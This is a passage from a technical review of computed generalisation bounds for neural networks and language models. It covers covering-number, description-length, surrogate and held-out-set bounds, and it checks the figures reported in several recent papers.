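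The residual networks fit the theory better, since both the gap and the dimension fell overall. However, the reported effective rank in ResNet-110 is 0 for most of the sampled layers, including the input. By definition, then, no allowed change to the first layer's weights could move the outputs by more than about ε. Either ε is too large for a useful bound, or the computation underestimates how strongly the first layer affects the output. An underestimate is plausible, because Li and Xu treated the residual networks as fully connected and estimated this effect by a product of spectral norms, which can be tiny for a deep network even when the shortcut connections carry the signal.

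The feature-rank bound also cannot explain Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Reversing the noise coordinates changes neither the length of the weight vector nor the effective ranks, so the bound has the same value for the trained classifier on S and on S′. The bound also limits how far training error can exceed test error, since we can apply it to 1 minus the loss. It must therefore be at least 0.99 on S′, and so at least 0.99 on S.

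### The condition for computing the bound

Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the activations on new data as well as on the training set. To compute the bound from the training set alone, they assume that the training activations represent the new ones. In directions where the training activations are large, the activations on new data must not be much larger. In all other directions, they must be too small to matter at radius ε. Both conditions must hold for every layer, every allowed setting of the weights and every radius up to a fixed limit. Li and Xu do not prove that the conditions hold for deep networks and pose this as an open problem.

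Taken literally, the condition fails for wide networks. Some weight settings leave a unit inactive on every training input but active on some new ones. In that unit's direction, all the training activations are 0 but some new ones are not, which violates the second requirement when ε is small enough. A weaker condition, limited to trained networks and the radii that matter for the bound, might still hold.

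Li and Xu suggest sample splitting as another route. Inputs kept out of training would show which directions a given trained network's activations use on new data, and they need no labels because activations do not depend on labels. Nagarajan also turns to unlabelled data at the end of his thesis, but he uses it to estimate the test error directly, without any measure of complexity.

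## What the bounds give when they are computed

Covering-number bounds are usually stated with unspecified constants, but one can work out the constants and calculate the bound for a trained network. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, did this for five bounds on networks that classify MNIST digits. All five were vacuous for MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the paper compares how many images each bound would need to become non-vacuous.

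### How many examples a covering bound needs

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani define the NVAC of a bound for a network trained on n examples. They suppose that the training set contains every example c times, which replaces n by cn in the bound and changes nothing else. The NVAC is the value of cn at the smallest c for which the training loss plus the bound on the gap is at most 1. This threshold is lenient, since guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 0.9.

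The baseline was a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 250 units each, which has about 324,000 weights. Three of the five bounds came from a 1999 textbook by Anthony and Bartlett. One uses Lipschitz constants, one uses the norms of the weights, and one uses the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The fourth was the spectral margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and the fifth was the paper's own.

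The measured gap between training and test error was 1.8 percentage points. The two best bounds, the paper's own and the Lipschitz one, needed roughly 10^11 to 10^12 images, more than a million times the size of MNIST. Bounds based on norms, including the spectral one, did worse than bounds based on the number of weights. The plot for different depths has an axis reaching 10^33, and it leaves out the textbook norm bound because that bound was too large.

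Their own bound adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the output of every layer. Without noise, a cover has to allow for each layer stretching the errors of the previous one. With noise, two outputs at distance ε become two probability distributions, and the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε/(2σ). Later layers can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so this limit still holds after them. The entropy depends on σ only through its logarithm, and the bound is smaller than the others even at σ = 10^(−240). Noise that small doesn't change an activation of typical size in 64-bit arithmetic.

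Counting the networks that 32-bit weights can represent gives a better bound than all five. It requires about 11 examples per weight, or 3.6 million images for the baseline network, tens of thousands of times fewer than the best covering bound requires. The NVAC also makes norm-based bounds look better than they are, because it keeps the weights fixed as n grows, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norms can grow with n.

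*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) evaluates a 2023 norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues. The bound limits the error rate to 3.1 million for a convolutional network on MNIST and to 3.8 × 10^19 for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The paper also evaluates Than and Phan's partition formula, which gives 87% and 91%, compared with 90% for random guessing. The theorem behind that formula is false.

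### Charging a model for its description

The bounds that do fall below the trivial value replace the cover with a code. Before seeing the data, choose a code that gives every model a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If L(f) is the length of the string for f, the numbers 2^(−L(f)) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the models' unequal shares in the union bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, every model then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

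gap(f) ≤ √( (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the bound that has no radius ε and therefore no 2ε term. The method replaces the trained network with a nearby model that has a short code and measures that model's training loss directly. The guarantee therefore applies only to the replacement model.

Generalisation bounds can be computed for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model answers problems and a program checks the answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this in three steps in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights.

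1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) large enough to learn freely.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student differs from the base model only through 16 numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 numbers in all.
3. They rounded these numbers to five possible values.

For mathematics, the student's description takes L = 7,726 bits, and there were 456,285 training problems. L ln 2 is 5,355, so with δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is √(5,358/912,570) = 0.077. The paper's own formula gives 0.109, because it also allows for randomness in the answers and for estimating the training accuracy from only 4,096 problems. If the description instead listed all 4 billion weights at 16 bits each, it would take about 22 billion problems to bring the bound down to 1.

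The calculation is valid only if the base model does not depend on the training problems, because the code describes only the changes to it. The mathematics problems were public before Qwen3.5 came out, so its pretraining data may have included some of them.

This approach goes back to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 used PAC-Bayes theory to compute informative bounds for small networks with random weights. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues combined the approach with standard compression software and gave the first informative guarantees for realistic ImageNet architectures, though these guarantees apply to the compressed networks. Zhou and colleagues also found that networks that overfit more take more bits to describe.

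### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has loss ln V, so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below ln V. The first informative bounds for language models, in 2023, counted each training document as one example, so the sample size n was small and the models had to be severely compressed.

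Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, report that the models covered by those earlier bounds generated poor text. They count tokens rather than documents as data points, which allows milder compression, and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses a martingale argument that compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. On its own, such an argument bounds the loss when we redraw the next token after a training context, but not the loss on new contexts.

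Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound by taking the variance of the loss into account. In the form that Qiu and colleagues use, the penalty added to the training loss is

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C, where C ≈ L ln 2 / D.

D is the number of training tokens, and Σ is a term that depends on the variance. With 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for large models, and V = 50,257, C is 0.139 at 4 bits per weight and the penalty is at least 2.0. At 1 bit per weight, the penalty is at least 0.64. The trivial value is 10.8.

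Rounding a model's weights to far fewer than 4 bits each usually damages the model. Qiu and colleagues reach about 1 bit per weight by encoding the training process instead of the final weights. A student model with known initial weights generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed. A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one candidate by a rule that makes the picked batch resemble a sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only which candidate was picked. Anyone with the code can repeat the training and get the same student.

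Each choice takes few bits when teacher and student already make similar predictions, so the length of the code doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Writing out the code would take time exponential in the difference between the two models, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it. Their bound is lower than the bound for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and it improves as models and data grow together. The bound applies to the student, whose loss can be higher than the teacher's.

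A guarantee is possible for an unmodified language model if only the prompt is chosen using the data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* gives one for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, weighting each prompt by the probability that a language model gives it after a short introduction to the task. The prompt with the best bound is "Is this hate speech?", whose weight is e^(−17.4), equivalent to about 25 bits. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.468 on its error with 90% confidence. Its error on test data is 0.112, and a coin toss would have an error of 0.5.

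However, that limit does not match the 160 examples stated for it. The bound has the form

e + √(2eK/n) + 2K/n,

where e is the training error of 0.131 and K is 17.4 + ln(2√n/δ). For n = 160 this gives 0.61, which is vacuous. The published value corresponds to about 256 examples.

### Guarantees for the original network

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified network f using a simpler surrogate h. The error of f is at most the error of h plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and estimating that share takes only unlabelled data. Negrea and colleagues also use a surrogate, but they derive the distance between the models instead of measuring it.

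On MNIST, the compressed surrogate takes about 40 bytes to encode, given a network pretrained on a fifth of the training data. Its error is at most 2.45%, and its disagreement with the original network adds 1.0 points, so the original's error is at most 3.45%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's error is at most 20.2% and the disagreement adds 14.9 points. The surrogate misclassifies 15% of the test images and the original 5.8%, so they disagree often.

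The tightest bounds, 1.8% and 17.4%, come from training a surrogate on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so they are test-set bounds for the surrogate.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features, of which 24,399 appeared in a calibration sample. The bound's penalty depends on the number of ways to choose such a pool of features. On 70,000 other sequences, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, the trivial value is 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. These figures are for predictions mixed half and half with uniform guessing, which keeps the loss bounded.

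Nearly half of the 14.84 bits is avoidable. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the logarithm of the number of pools as 24,575, but it is about 1,050, because choosing 24,399 features amounts to leaving out 177. Using the true value lowers the bound to about 9.3 bits. Using all the features would leave only one possible pool and no penalty for the choice. The model and autoencoder are fixed before the evaluation data arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the model, as they acknowledge.

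### Comparison with a held-out test set

With a held-out set, Hoeffding's bound for a single model applies. The description-length bound differs from it only by adding L ln 2 to ln(1/δ), so it is as good as a held-out set of

n · ln(1/δ) / (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples. For Zhu and colleagues' mathematics student, this comes to 255, so 255 held-out problems would give the same guarantee as 456,285 training problems. For a cover at one radius, the metric entropy takes the place of L ln 2. The even-or-odd digit network had an entropy of 1.71 million, so its 60,000 training images are worth about a tenth of one held-out image.

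The table gives the error bar of a held-out set next to the other computed bounds. For the two image networks, the error bar assumes that the held-out set is the images on which Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement, with labels, and that the error rate on those images equals the test error.

| Source and task | What the bound covers | Bound | Trivial value | Measured | Held-out error bar |
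|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, hate speech | Original model with the chosen prompt | 0.468 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.085 |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | Original model, smoothed predictions | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits | 7.37 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, Gemma-2B | Original model, smoothed predictions | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits | 6.43 bits | 0.09 bits |
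| Bazinet and colleagues, MNIST | Original network | 3.45% | 90% | 0.50% | 0.2 points |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Original network | 35.1% | 90% | 5.84% | 0.6 points |

Zhu and colleagues' bounds for four kinds of task are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. They also prove that testing the student on independent problems removes the description-length term. With 4,096 new problems and 64 answers to each, the error bar is 2.4 points.

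A held-out set uses data that could have gone into training, and choosing among many models on the same set again requires a union bound over those models. Neither drawback is large when data are plentiful. The surrogate method makes more sense when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It can also compare two models when neither has an informative bound. Bazinet and colleagues use it to show that some 4-bit versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 differ from the originals by at most about 2 points in error on Amazon reviews.

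### Ranking models and explaining training

Bounds below the trivial value can still rank models incorrectly. On the same reviews, Bazinet and colleagues report test losses of 0.010 for GPT-2 and 0.012 for DistilBERT, but bounds of 0.152 and 0.059. GPT-2 has the looser bound because its surrogate was worse. Its bound is below the maximum loss of 0.18 but above 0.08, the loss of a model that always gives both answers equal probability. The bounds on the error rate are below 50% for both models.

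Conversely, a vacuous bound can rank models well. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and scored over 40 complexity measures on how well they ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Only the order counted, so multiplying a measure by a billion would not have changed its score. Some norm-based measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so they tended to rank the networks the wrong way round.

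Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in 2020 that a measure can do well on average over many settings but fail badly for particular changes, such as a change of width. They proposed judging measures by their worst cases. Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, when models are overparameterised, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned model can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and distributions. A tight bound for such models therefore has to rely on something specific to the algorithm or the data.

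A held-out set gives a tight limit and can rank models, but it doesn't explain why training works. A short description gives part of the explanation, because few models have short codes and a bad one among them is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. It leaves open why training finds a model that compresses well. When Zhu and colleagues trained their tiny student adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the bounds were 15 points lower on average. A good short description existed, but finding it took a search with a much larger adapter, and the bound does not account for that search.

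Qiu and colleagues' code is closer to an explanation because it follows training step by step. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach a fixed loss, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data and then rose, which they interpret as gradual memorisation. But their code can only get longer as training continues, even if the model forgets what it learned earlier. So once the training loss levels off, the bound would rise whether or not the model was overfitting.
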